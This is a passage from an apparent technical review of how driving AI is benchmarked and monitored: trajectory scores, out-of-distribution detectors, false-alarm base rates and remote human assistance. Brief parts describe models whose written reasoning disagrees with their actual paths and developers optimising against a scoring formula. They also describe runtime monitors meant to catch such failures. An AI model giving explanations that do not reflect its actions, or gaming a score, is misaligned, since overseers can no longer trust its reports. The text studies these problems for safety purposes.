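The errors in metres quoted so far measure how far a predicted path lies from the one a human driver took. This measure works fairly well in ordinary traffic, because there is often only one sensible thing to do, but in an unusual scene it can give a better score to a worse path. Suppose a sofa lies in the middle of a wide road, and the recorded driver passed 2 m to the left of it. A model that passes 2 m to the right is safe but 4 m from the recorded path. A model that drives straight into the sofa is only 2 m from that path, so it scores better.

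Xu and colleagues designed the Rater Feedback Score to avoid this problem. Waymo's dataset has 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each. Reviewers rated three possible paths from 0 to 10 at one critical moment in a segment. They deducted 2 points for a major fault, such as an unsafe or illegal movement, and 1 point for a minor one, such as needless braking. At least one of the three paths had to be acceptable.

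A model's path earns the full rating of a reference path if it stays within a set distance of it. At 11 m/s or more, the limits after 3 seconds are 1 m to the side and 4 m ahead or behind. After 5 seconds they are 1.8 m and 7.2 m, and all of them shrink at lower speeds. Outside the limits, the score is

s × 0.1^(m − 1)

where s is the reference path's rating and m is the model's distance from it as a multiple of the limit, using whichever direction is worse. The model gets the best result from the three reference paths, averaged over the two times. For example, a path that is 1.5 m to the side of a reference path rated 10 scores 10 × 0.1^0.5 = 3.2 at 3 seconds. If it is back within the limits at 5 seconds, it scores 10 there and 6.6 overall.

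An average of 8 is less impressive than it sounds because no path can score below 4. In one of Waymo's examples, a model that turned right still received a 4, even though every reference path turned left.

The best published scores are close together. *DriveMA* (May 2026) reported 8.08 for its vision-language-action model and 8.04 for RAP, an end-to-end planner without a language model. On the scenes Waymo picked by hand as especially challenging, a smaller version of DriveMA scored 7.25 and RAP scored 7.20. These gaps are too small to show that general knowledge from language makes much difference to this score.

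### Threats behind a good score

In June 2026, Sun, Zheng and colleagues asked human annotators a more direct question in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*: does the model's path add a danger absent from the human driver's path? Their method, FluidTest, sorts dangers into 32 types based largely on California's driver handbook. AI agents classify each added danger and gather evidence for it, and people review the final results. The researchers applied the method to 151 scenes from Waymo's validation data, after removing scenes that were too uncertain to judge or in which the human driver kept a constant speed.

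| Model | Human-rated score | Average distance from the human path | Paths with an added threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poutine (a reimplementation) | 7.89 | 2.44 m | 65% |
| VMA (the FluidTest team's own) | 8.06 | 2.46 m | 53% |
| RAP | 8.04 | 2.62 m | 51% |

The human-rated scores come from larger sets of scenes than the other two columns. Poutine, a vision-language model, stayed closest to the human paths but added threats most often. High human ratings did not rule out added threats either, since 40% of the paths in the top-rated group added one. In one scene, the human driver yielded to a cyclist, but a path that failed to yield still scored 10 because the reviewers had given full marks to a reference path that did not yield either.

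About half of Poutine's added threats are in the group for poor driving quality, so the 65% is not a crash rate. Threats of collision appeared in 17% of its paths and 9% of RAP's. The judgements are also partly subjective. Three of the project's researchers agreed with one another on 79% of scenes, but outside annotators were less consistent. FluidTest also still uses one human path as the standard, although it measures whether a departure is dangerous rather than how large it is. Even so, a 17% rate of added collision threats is hard to reconcile with a score of nearly 8 out of 10.

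The nuReasoning benchmark, which Huang and colleagues released in May 2026, contains 20,000 clips of 20 seconds each, with 1,000 of them held back for testing. Its planning score is

NC × DA × (0.3 EP + 0.2 C + 0.5 HL)

NC measures whether the car avoids collisions that would be its fault, and DA measures whether it stays on drivable ground. These two multiply the rest, so comfort cannot compensate for a crash. EP is progress along the route, C is comfort, and HL is similarity to the recorded human path. Huang and colleagues gave HL half the weight in the brackets because they considered the human path the most informative reference available. That weighting is reasonable, but it brings back some of the sofa problem.

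Huang and colleagues tested Alpamayo-1.5, an NVIDIA model, without training it on their data. It scored 50.5 out of 100. DiffusionDrive, an end-to-end planner that they did train on the data, scored 57.9, and the best version of nuVLA, their own vision-language-action model, scored 73.1. Alpamayo-1.5 and DiffusionDrive were almost equal at avoiding collisions, with 90.3 and 90.2. Most of the difference in their totals comes from similarity to the human path, where they scored 33.8 and 52.0 (calculated). Alpamayo-1.5 may therefore have generalised better than its total suggests, and part of the difference may come from a different driving style.

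The nuVLA model scored 52.6 on nuReasoning when trained on NAVSIM, another driving benchmark, and 65.0 when trained on nuReasoning's own paths. Different cameras may explain part of the gap, but a driver that generalised fully would not lose 12 points when tested on another fleet's recordings.

### Proposed paths and actual driving

All three benchmarks are open-loop, meaning that a model receives a recorded scene and proposes a path, but no car follows it. If the path drifts towards a kerb, the model never has to recover, because the drift does not change what it receives next. In a closed-loop test, the model controls a simulated or real car, so small errors can build up. Xu and colleagues chose open-loop scoring because realistic sensor simulation is so resource-intensive, and they acknowledge the limitation.

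A change can improve closed-loop results much more than open-loop ones, so open-loop tests alone may understate its value. When NVIDIA replaced an older decoder with flow matching, the open-loop error fell by 5%, from 0.681 to 0.644 m. In closed-loop simulation, the average distance between incidents in which the car was at fault rose from 0.59 to 1.27 km.

In NVIDIA's closed-loop test, the other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does, so they never brake for it or give way. The results also exclude incidents that happen when the car is more than 4 m from its recorded path, because the simulated images become less reliable there. An incident during a wide swerve round an obstacle could therefore go uncounted.

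Short clips also leave out memory. Alpamayo-R1 received 2 seconds of history in these experiments, and nuVLA received images from the current moment and one second earlier. If traffic had hidden an officer's signal for 3 seconds, neither model's images would have shown it, and remembering such a signal may have been necessary at the intersection in May 2026.

### Whether the written reasoning matters

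A model can write a sensible explanation but drive differently. NVIDIA measured this by comparing a model's explanations with its path. The two matched in 62% of cases before reinforcement learning. When engineers rewarded only the quality of the reasoning, its average grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the explanations matched the path in only 53% of cases.

Adding a reward for agreement raised the figure to 85%. This is a substantial improvement, but the check compares only broad manoeuvres. If the text mentions braking for a cyclist and the car brakes, the check counts that as agreement even if the model would have braked without the cyclist. To find out whether the cyclist affected the decision, engineers would have to remove the cyclist from the scene and see whether the path changed.

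Writing out the reasoning also takes time. On an NVIDIA workstation processor, Alpamayo-R1 took 99 milliseconds to produce a path, including 70 for the reasoning. A car at 50 km/h travels about 1 m in 70 milliseconds, which seems acceptable if the reasoning improves the path. The version of nuVLA that wrote out its reasoning took 1.7 seconds, in which a car at the same speed would travel about 24 m. It scored 70.2, slightly less than a comparable version that wrote no reasoning, which scored 70.9 and took 0.2 seconds.

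Reasoning may be more useful during training than while driving. Huang and colleagues trained nuVLA to answer questions about where things were, why the driver acted and what would have happened otherwise. This raised its score from 65.0 to 73.1, even though it wrote no reasoning while choosing a path. If that result holds in closed-loop tests, developers could get much of the benefit of reasoning without the delay of generating it on the road, but they would lose the written explanation.

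That loss matters because these models are hard to inspect. After the Tempe collision, investigators could trace the failure to particular design decisions. An end-to-end model's behaviour is spread over billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers have no line of code to correct, so they usually have to retrain the model and test whether the fault has gone. Supporters reply that a modular system's learned parts are opaque too, and that an end-to-end model can output detected objects or written reasons alongside its path. This helps with debugging, but an explanation that disagrees with the path 15% of the time is much less reliable than a direct inspection.

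### Training for the test

A benchmark loses some of its value once developers train for it. Poutine's developers used the Rater Feedback Score as the reward in reinforcement learning, while AutoVLA's developers, working on a similar model, used distance from the human path. Poutine scored 7.99 and AutoVLA 7.56. Xu and colleagues attribute much of Poutine's larger gain to its reward, although the models also differed in their training data. The higher score could reflect better driving, a better fit to the scoring formula, or both. The FluidTest results do not show which, because the reimplementation matched Poutine's base version rather than its best one.

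Organisers can keep test answers secret, as Waymo and nuReasoning do. Sun and colleagues also plan to keep changing FluidTest's test scenes. Secrecy prevents a model from memorising answers, but the scoring formula can still reward bad paths. On a sharp bend, one VMA path headed for the edge of the road but scored 10 because it was close enough to a path that reviewers had liked.

Even a perfect benchmark would not stop a model from making confident errors. An end-to-end model produces a path even for scenes unlike anything in its training, and a bad path can look as smooth as a good one. Developers can sample several paths and treat large differences between them as a warning, but a model that has learned the wrong behaviour may produce similar paths that are all wrong. Many engineers therefore want a separate check on whether a scene is similar enough to the training data to trust the model's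 path.

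## The case for detecting the unfamiliar while driving

An automated driving system would not have to handle every unfamiliar situation if it could recognise when it was in one. It could slow down, stop or ask a person for help, and engineers could study the recording afterwards. Recognising the unfamiliar may also be easier than handling it, as when a driver can't identify an object in the road but can still tell that it isn't part of the road.

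A runtime monitor is a component that makes such checks during driving. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews the methods from the point of view of safety engineering. It uses the example of a traffic sign detector built for Europe to show what a monitor might have to flag. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's operational design domain, while a rare European sign is inside it but may hardly appear in the training data. Because of how it was trained, the detector may also fail to learn a sign that does appear in the data. A check for unfamiliar input is likely to flag the Chinese sign but unlikely to flag the badly learned one, because that sign looks like the training data.

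### How a detector scores a scene

Most detectors reduce a scene to a single number and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold. The simplest detectors use a classifier's confidence in its output. The classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. If even the highest probability is low, the input may be unfamiliar.

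Softmax uses only the differences between logits, which discards useful information. Suppose the logits for car, truck and pedestrian are 10, 2 and 1 for one image and 3, −5 and −6 for another. Softmax gives "car" a probability of 99.95% both times, although the evidence for a car is much weaker in the second image. The energy score keeps the difference:

E(x) = −T · log Σ exp(fᵢ(x)/T)

Here fᵢ(x) is the logit for class i, and T is a constant, set to 1 in this example. The energies are about −10 and −3, and the higher value suggests a less familiar image. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) gives a real pair of images, one familiar and one novel, with softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

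Other detectors measure distance in feature space. Before a network computes its logits, it summarises the image as a list of numbers called features. The detector stores the average features of each class in the training data and measures how far a new image lies from the nearest average:

D(x) = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Here z is the new image's features, μ_c is the average for class c, and Σ describes how much each feature normally varies and how the features vary together. The score is the square of the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from the average in units of normal variation. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10. An image that is 5 units from the average scores 25 if the difference is in the first feature, but only 0.25 if it is in the second.

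An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately for the same task. Engineers treat disagreement among the networks as a warning. Running several networks takes more computing time than running one, and networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake. Hodge, Paterson and Habli consider ensembles inadequate for most safety-critical monitoring on the road, but useful for testing beforehand.

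An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then rebuilds it. Engineers train it only on familiar scenes, so it should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly, and a large reconstruction error suggests that a scene is unfamiliar. This error is a less reliable signal for scenes near the edge of the training data.

### What the usual measures mean

Engineers often set the threshold using only familiar scenes, because they have no representative collection of unfamiliar ones. They might choose the value that 95% or 99% of familiar scenes fall below.

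Researchers use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. It equals the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen unfamiliar scene as more unfamiliar than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

A vehicle has to use one particular threshold, though, and AUROC does not show how many false alarms that threshold will produce. Researchers measure false alarms with the false-positive rate at 95% detection. They set the threshold so the detector catches 95% of unfamiliar cases, then calculate the share of familiar cases it wrongly flags. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) notes that a detector no better than chance scores about 95%.

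Many papers on image classification use the same name for a different quantity, the share of novel images the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs, Liu and colleagues reduced this share from an average of 51% with softmax confidence to 33% with energy.

### One novel scene in 100,000

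Suppose that one scene in 100,000 is novel, and that a detector catches 95% of novel scenes and raises a false alarm on 1% of familiar ones. In ten million scenes, it would catch 95 of the 100 novel ones but also flag 99,999 familiar ones, so only about one alarm in 1,050 would be real.

The general formula, which *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) applies to detectors of AI-generated images, is

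precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)a)

where precision is the share of alarms that are real, π is the share of scenes that are novel, d is the detection rate and a is the false-alarm rate. When π is tiny, the false alarms in the denominator swamp everything else.

Suppose a fleet of 1,000 robotaxis each drive 10 hours a day, and a scene lasts 10 seconds. The fleet passes through 3.6 million scenes a day, 36 of them novel. The detector catches about 34 of these and raises about 36,000 false alarms, or one every 17 minutes in each car. If a person spent 30 seconds on each alarm, the fleet would need 300 hours of work a day to find 34 novel scenes, and the staff would soon learn to expect false alarms. To make half of the alarms real, engineers would have to cut false alarms from one scene in 100 to about one in 105,000 without losing any detections (all figures here are calculated).

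This problem doesn't show up in tests that use a balanced mix of familiar and novel scenes. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) measured the effect outside driving. A detector's alarms were right 95.5% of the time on average in two collections where the target was common, but only 18.3% of the time in a third, where about one item in ten was a target. Novel scenes in the fleet example are about 10,000 times rarer than targets in that third collection.

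Defenders of monitoring can reply that false alarms are tolerable when the car's response is mild. Lifting off the accelerator for a second does much less harm than stopping in a traffic lane. Engineers can also require two detectors to agree before raising an alarm. If both had the rates given above and made their mistakes independently, about one alarm in 12 would be real, though the pair would miss 10% of novel scenes instead of 5% (calculated). But the same glare is likely to mislead two detectors that use the same camera, so the true gain would be smaller.

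### Odd images and odd objects

Snow or a blurred lens can make an image odd even when the street contains nothing unusual. The road can also contain an odd object, such as a sofa, or an ordinary object can behave oddly, as the truck did in Las Vegas. A monitor designed to detect one of these may be useless for another.

The scores described above apply naturally to whole images, but to find an odd object, a detector has to score each pixel or region. Researchers often train such detectors on Cityscapes, a set of street images labelled with 19 classes, and test them on objects outside those classes. The SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark has one track for larger anomalies anywhere in the scene and another for small obstacles on the road, as *SAFe* (2026) describes.

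Results on these tests have improved a lot. *OoDDINO* (2025) compares methods on Fishyscapes Static, a benchmark with artificially inserted objects. When set to detect 95% of anomalous pixels, softmax confidence wrongly flagged 23% of normal pixels and Mahalanobis distance 12%, while RPL, a 2023 method, flagged less than 1%. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reported a false-positive rate of 2.9% on the SegmentMeIfYouCan track for larger anomalies, without retraining the underlying network.

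These rates are measured per pixel, so they cannot be used directly in the fleet calculation. In an image of 2 million pixels, 2.9% is 58,000 pixels (calculated). Software can easily filter these out if they are scattered along the edges of buildings, but the car may brake unnecessarily if they form a patch in its lane.

### Ordinary vehicles behaving oddly

The reversing truck in Las Vegas was unusual only in its motion. Each frame showed a tractor, a trailer and a street, and could have looked familiar. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, argue more generally that a planner acts on predicted movements, so a monitor that checks only single frames can miss a bad forecast.

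One approach is to learn what normal paths look like and flag the rest. The test sets for this approach are small. *Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectories for Automated Driving* (2021) used 113 normal and 33 abnormal scenes of two simulated cars on a highway, including a wrong-way driver. *A Benchmark for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectories* (Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2022) compared 11 methods on 160 urban sequences that combined recorded traffic with simulated abnormal driving.

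Another approach is to monitor prediction error. The software forecasts where another vehicle will go, waits, and measures how wrong the forecast was. A single large error means little, because forecasts are often poor at busy junctions even when nothing is unusual. Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, therefore collect the errors in blocks of 50, compare each block with the pattern of errors on the training data, and add up the excess:

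W ← max(0, W + D − ζ)

Here D is the difference between the block and the training pattern, and ζ is an allowance for ordinary variation. In normal traffic, W tends to fall back to zero. If the difference persists, W climbs past a threshold b and the monitor raises an alarm. The comparison uses pairs of consecutive errors, so it also responds if good and bad forecasts start to alternate in an unusual way.

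Guo and Su tested this method on recordings from American highways (NGSIM), mixed urban traffic in Boston and Singapore (nuScenes) and dense traffic in Beijing (ApolloScape). The table compares it with IGMM, which scores each moment separately, and Mode-CUSUM, their earlier cumulative method. Each cell gives AUROC, then the false-positive rate at 95% detection.

| Dataset | IGMM | Mode-CUSUM | New method |
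|---|---|---|---|
| NGSIM | 0.74, 57% | 0.88, 36% | 0.93, 24% |
| nuScenes | 0.69, 65% | 0.82, 43% | 0.89, 31% |
| ApolloScape | 0.62, 73% | 0.77, 51% | 0.84, 39% |

Accumulating evidence clearly helps, but a monitor with a false-positive rate of 24% would be unusable in a fleet, so engineers would have to raise the alarm threshold b. According to Guo and Su's theorems, the upper limit on the average delay before an alarm then grows in proportion to b, while the guaranteed average time between false alarms grows exponentially. This is a good trade-off and probably the best technical answer to the base-rate problem. The theorems assume that the errors follow the statistical model and that the change is larger than the allowance ζ.

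Even so, the Las Vegas truck might have gone undetected. The forecasting models in these experiments had average errors of 0.7 to 1.6 m in normal traffic. If the shuttle's software had predicted that the tractor would stay where it was, the tractor's speed of 0.3 m/s would have produced an error of 0.9 m after three seconds, which is within that range. Collecting a block of 50 errors also takes 5 seconds at ten forecasts a second, and the truck reached the stationary shuttle in 11 seconds (calculated).

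### Checking an assumption while driving

A more direct monitor checks the assumptions behind the vehicle's plan. The shuttle's plan depended partly on the truck not coming closer once the shuttle had stopped. A check that allowed the gap to shrink by 0.3 m would have raised an alarm after about 1 second, leaving 10 seconds before contact (calculated). In Phoenix, software could have compared the direction the towed pickup pointed with the direction it moved. Neither check requires the software to recognise anything as new.

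The rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety can serve the same purpose, as *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) notes in its overview of runtime monitors. For example, software can immediately detect that a car ahead is braking harder than the rules assume. Other monitors compare the planned path with the predicted motion of nearby vehicles. *AutoAgent0* (2026) surrounds an end-to-end model with a rule-based program that checks each proposed path against stated safety criteria. If no path passes, the program lets a separate planner take over.

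*Drive the Thoughts* proposes checking whether a model's planned path matches the manoeuvre described in its written reasoning. This check could catch some of the mismatches that remained in Alpamayo-R1 after training. But if the model has misread the scene, its text and path may match and both be wrong.

Checks on assumptions have the same weakness as lists of scenarios, because somebody has to write down each assumption. They also produce false alarms. Pedestrians often walk close to a stationary shuttle, so the gap check would need a further condition, perhaps that the approaching object is a vehicle on course to hit the shuttle. Monitoring prediction error requires less foresight from developers but responds more slowly, which is a good reason to use both methods.

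### Whether novelty means danger

A vehicle can crash in a familiar scene. The crash in Santa Monica involved a child near a school, which is not statistically unusual. A vehicle can also drive safely through an unfamiliar scene. Hodge, Paterson and Habli mention a robot trained in buildings with white ceilings. A black ceiling may trigger its novelty detector, although the colour does not affect obstacle avoidance.

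*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) tested how well novelty detection catches a classifier's errors by simulating a perfect detector. The researchers used two types of image classifier and 27 sets of unusual images, with known labels that let the detector flag every unusual image and no others. When the unusual images showed unknown classes, the detector still missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most cases, because those errors occurred on familiar images. It missed more when the researchers altered the images, such as by blurring them. It also rejected many correct answers. In one example, brightening the images reduced a classifier's accuracy from 94% to 80%, so an alarm on every brightened image would have been unnecessary four times out of five.

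An alarm may be useful even if the scene turns out to be harmless. Hodge, Paterson and Habli point out that a safety case, the argument that a system is acceptably safe, is made for an intended domain and provides no guarantee outside it. That justifies recording the event, though perhaps not stopping the car.

Guérin and colleagues prefer to judge monitors by whether they catch the model's errors, regardless of what the input looks like. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, 2026) applied this idea to VAD, an end-to-end planner, by training monitors to predict when the planner's path would be far from the recorded one. A monitor using the planner's internal features reached an AUROC of 0.868, while one using only the car's own state, the driving command and the planned path reached 0.924. For LaneSegNet, which maps lanes, the AUROCs were 0.780 with internal features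 and 0.825 with only the model's outputs.

This is good news for outside inspectors, who may not have access to a model's internals. However, the better VAD monitor received no direct information about other road users. It may have learned that certain speeds and turns usually go with larger errors, which would not help it recognise an unusual truck. Distance from a recorded path is also an imperfect measure of danger, as the sofa example showed.

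### Testing on novelties that researchers chose

A benchmark for unfamiliar objects can contain only objects that its makers have found or invented. According to the survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), Fishyscapes includes synthetic objects, and the anomalies in RoadAnomaly21 are real objects outside the 19 Cityscapes classes. The prediction-error study has a similar limitation, because Guo and Su created their unusual cases by shifting recorded paths by about half a metre on average and at most 1 m at any point. This raised the forecasting error from 1.17 to 2.89 m. They intended the shifts to represent the effects of snow-covered roads, emergency vehicles and other hazards, but a shifted path is weak evidence about a real emergency vehicle.

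*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the most thorough criticism. A classifier learns only the features that separate its own classes, so it may fail to distinguish a novel object that shares those features. When Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, Mahalanobis distance barely distinguished dogs from the familiar images, with an AUROC of 0.537. In a comparison of 14 larger models, detectors based on confidence or energy accepted more than 60% of novel images on average when they accepted 95% of familiar ones. Li and colleagues also argue that ensembles get worse at detecting novel inputs as training data grows, because their members become more certain.

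Adding a class for "anything else" only partly solves the problem, because the network has to learn that class from examples. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. The network was good at placing bottles and cans in the "anything else" class, but not hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than they resemble cups.

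Benchmark designers have made the tests harder. ISSU, for example, includes tests whose driving scenes come from a different source than the training images. Li and colleagues accept that training on much larger and more varied data helps, although the largest model they tested still could not separate some novel images from familiar ones. Hodge, Paterson and Habli warn that the training data of large models may already include the supposedly novel test objects.

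Much of this criticism concerns classifiers, but a driving system has other evidence. Lidar can detect a solid object without identifying it, and the software can check whether a vehicle moved as forecast, however it classified the vehicle. A more convincing test would use a monitor built before a known crash, such as the one with the pickup in Phoenix, and run it on the recording of that crash. The test should also include thousands of hours of uneventful driving, to measure how often the monitor raises false alarms.

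## The case for restricting, stopping and asking a person

When a monitor flags an unfamiliar scene, many engineers would rather the car did not try to interpret it alone. They would keep cars out of conditions the cars handle badly, have a car slow down or stop when its confidence is low, and let it ask a person. Koopman, a frequent critic of the industry, supports this approach because people have some common sense in situations they have never met and learned software has none. He takes the companies' reliance on remote staff as an admission that they cannot train a car for every edge case.

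### Enforcing the operating limits

An operational design domain protects people only if the car stays within it. Geographical limits are the easiest to enforce. The company marks the permitted roads on the car's digital map, and the route planner considers only those. Engineers can enforce a speed limit similarly, by capping the speeds the planner may choose.

Weather is harder to handle because it can change after a car has set out. A company can act on a forecast. According to Particle News, Waymo did this in December 2025, when it paused rides in the San Francisco Bay Area because of a flash flood warning. If the weather wasn't forecast, the car needs to detect it itself, for example by measuring how far its lidar still reaches in fog.

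A restriction can work even if nobody understands the fault it guards against. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, writes that Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during school bus hours, and that Waymo refused. Doing so would have prevented the cars from passing stopped buses in those hours, whatever the cause, but Waymo would have lost a good part of the day's business.

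But some events put a road outside a car's limits while the car is already on it. During the San Francisco power failure of December 2025, Waymo stopped offering rides at about 5.55 p.m., but the city received most reports of problem cars between 6 and 8 p.m. After a fleet stops offering rides, hundreds of its cars still have to drive somewhere. The city's fire and emergency departments later recommended linking their "avoid the area" messages to Waymo's software. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo's representative could not commit to this at a hearing in March 2026.

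### Continuing slowly, stopping in lane or pulling over

Driving on slowly makes sense if the car can still detect obstacles in time to stop for them. If fog cuts its reliable detection range to 15 m, and it needs half a second to react before braking at 4 m/s², it can drive at up to about 33 km/h (calculated). Slowing down helps little if the car detects everything but cannot interpret what it detects. For example, passing a school bus with its stop arm out is illegal even at low speed.

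Stopping in the lane is the quickest option, and the right one when any further movement might hurt somebody. After the collision in Santa Monica, the Waymo car stopped in its lane almost immediately. An employee in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). By contrast, the Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in 2023 started moving again before anyone had established where she was.

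Pulling over clears the lane, but it requires a free space and a safe way into it. Companies commonly have a car pull over if it loses contact with its remote staff. Aurora (2026), which develops driverless trucks, told US senator Edward Markey that a truck whose request goes unanswered would make a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway. Waymo wrote to Markey that its cars will also pull over after detecting a collision, whether or not a person confirms it. The company does not explain in the letter how a car first checks that nobody is underneath it.

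Stopping can itself be dangerous. On a freeway, a driver approaching at 65 mph needs about 100 m to stop, calculated with a 1.5-second reaction time and hard braking at 7 m/s². If a robotaxi has stopped just beyond a bend, the driver may not see it from that far away. For this situation, Waymo has built a tool that lets a specially trained employee prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph. As of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training.

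On city streets, the danger from a car that stops to be safe is more often to people waiting for help. On 1 March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) treats the incident as evidence of the limits of remote supervision when the public needs urgent intervention. When a robotaxi is in their way, San Francisco's firefighters try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's external speaker. If the company's staff cannot move the car, the firefighters may have to move it themselves, which can take them away from a fire.

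### How a car asks for help

Remote assistance is advice or decisions that a person elsewhere gives to a driverless vehicle. The driving software sends a request when it encounters something ambiguous, such as an unusual road closure. At Waymo, a matching system passes the request to an available assistant certified for that type of question. Nobody watches the car continuously before it sends a request.

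When a Waymo car asks a human assistant for help, the question is often multiple choice, according to a Waymo statement in The Autopian. The assistant sees live and recorded camera views and a three-dimensional map of what the sensors have detected, according to Techyes' *Waymo san francisco power outage*. Zoox, another robotaxi company, also shows its assistants what the car intends to do next. The assistant answers the question or proposes a path, then returns to the pool of assistants.

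The software still steers and brakes. In one of Waymo's examples, an assistant proposed a path and the car delayed taking it because a cyclist was about to cross. As a last resort, Tesla lets its employees take direct control of a car moving at no more than 2 mph and drive it at up to 10 mph.

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares a car's request for human help to phoning a friend. The company adds in its letter that cars sometimes ask even when they could proceed confidently, that they usually settle the question themselves before an answer arrives, and that they can reject advice. Zoox likewise told the senator that its cars would not act on guidance that conflicts with reality.

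Koopman rejects the comparison of remote assistance to phoning a friend. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he points out that a car can be "in charge of the dynamic driving task" while a person does some of the driving. The dispute is partly about what counts as driving. A remote assistant who wrongly reports a green light has not touched the accelerator, but has still decided that the car will enter the junction.

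### Koopman's four requirements

One of Koopman's four requirements for safe remote assistance is that a car can detect when it needs help. This is difficult for learned software, which can be wrong even when its confidence is high. Nothing in Waymo's explanation of the two collisions with a towed pickup suggests that either car's software registered uncertainty.

The assistant also needs to know enough about the situation, including what happened before the request. A live view may show a person on the ground but not whether the car hit them. It also may not show a "road closed" sign that the car passed a quarter of a mile back.

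The human assistant then needs enough time and control to solve the problem. Koopman estimates that understanding a complicated scene could take tens of seconds or longer, and traffic keeps moving in the meantime. Company policy may also forbid the vehicle movement that would solve the problem.

Finally, human assistants' mistakes have to be rare enough to tolerate, because the car often cannot correct them. Waymo withdraws an assistant's certification immediately after a mistake, requires retraining, and recertifies all assistants every six months.

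These four requirements are more useful for incidents in which a car has time to stop and assess the situation than for sudden ones. When a child runs out between parked cars, no one could answer a request for help in time, and Waymo does not intend remote assistance for avoiding collisions. Koopman's claim that every robotaxi incident in the news is a failure of one of the four therefore goes too far.

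### The school bus in Austin

One such incident took place at about 7.55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a month after Waymo had notified NHTSA of a recall over its cars' behaviour near school buses. The NTSB describes it in preliminary findings, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A bus had stopped on an undivided street in Austin to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three other cars then drove past the bus.

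The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car had passed, an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car and the car behind it then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and nobody crashed.

The car detected its own uncertainty and sent a query to a human assistant, which critics consider the hardest requirement to meet. It was stationary, so there was time for the assistant to answer. The answer was wrong, and the NTSB has not yet established why. The assistant may have had a poor view, or may have inferred from the passing traffic that the bus was not loading.

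*Remote Back Seat Operators*, an investigation by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on the companies' letters, raises two other explanations, that the connection was slow or that the assistant had no US driving licence. A slow connection seems unlikely because the stop arms were out both when the car stopped and when it drove past, so a picture a fraction of a second old would still have shown them. A missing licence also seems an unlikely explanation, because the assistant was in Michigan and the question was about what the bus was displaying rather than about Texas law.

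The senator's office has a stronger case when it doubts that cars reliably reject bad advice. A car can check a proposed path against its own sensor readings, as it did with the cyclist. But when it asks a question because it could not work out the answer itself, it has much less to check the reply against. Koopman makes the same point about traffic lights.

The software could still have allowed for the fact that a wrong "No" could have killed a child, while a wrong "Yes" would have kept an empty car waiting for perhaps a minute. Waymo could require two assistants to answer "No" before a car passes a possible school bus. If each wrongly answered "No" once in 500 requests, and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on the same request once in 250,000. The gain would be smaller if they saw the same pictures, as it is for two detectors on one camera.

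### The power failure in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and to ask an assistant for confirmation in some cases. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution when its fleet was new, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts.

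Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission in a filing that its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars began sending far more requests than usual, and answers slowed. The cars had instructions to wait for an answer, so some waited at dark junctions. Fortune (2025) reported that others stopped in the middle of a junction and forced drivers to swerve round them.

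Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help, though more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. KQED and SFCTA, the county transport authority, mistook the number of stops for the number of cars and reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. The count also includes stops for ordinary congestion, so it overstates how many stops dark traffic signals caused. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

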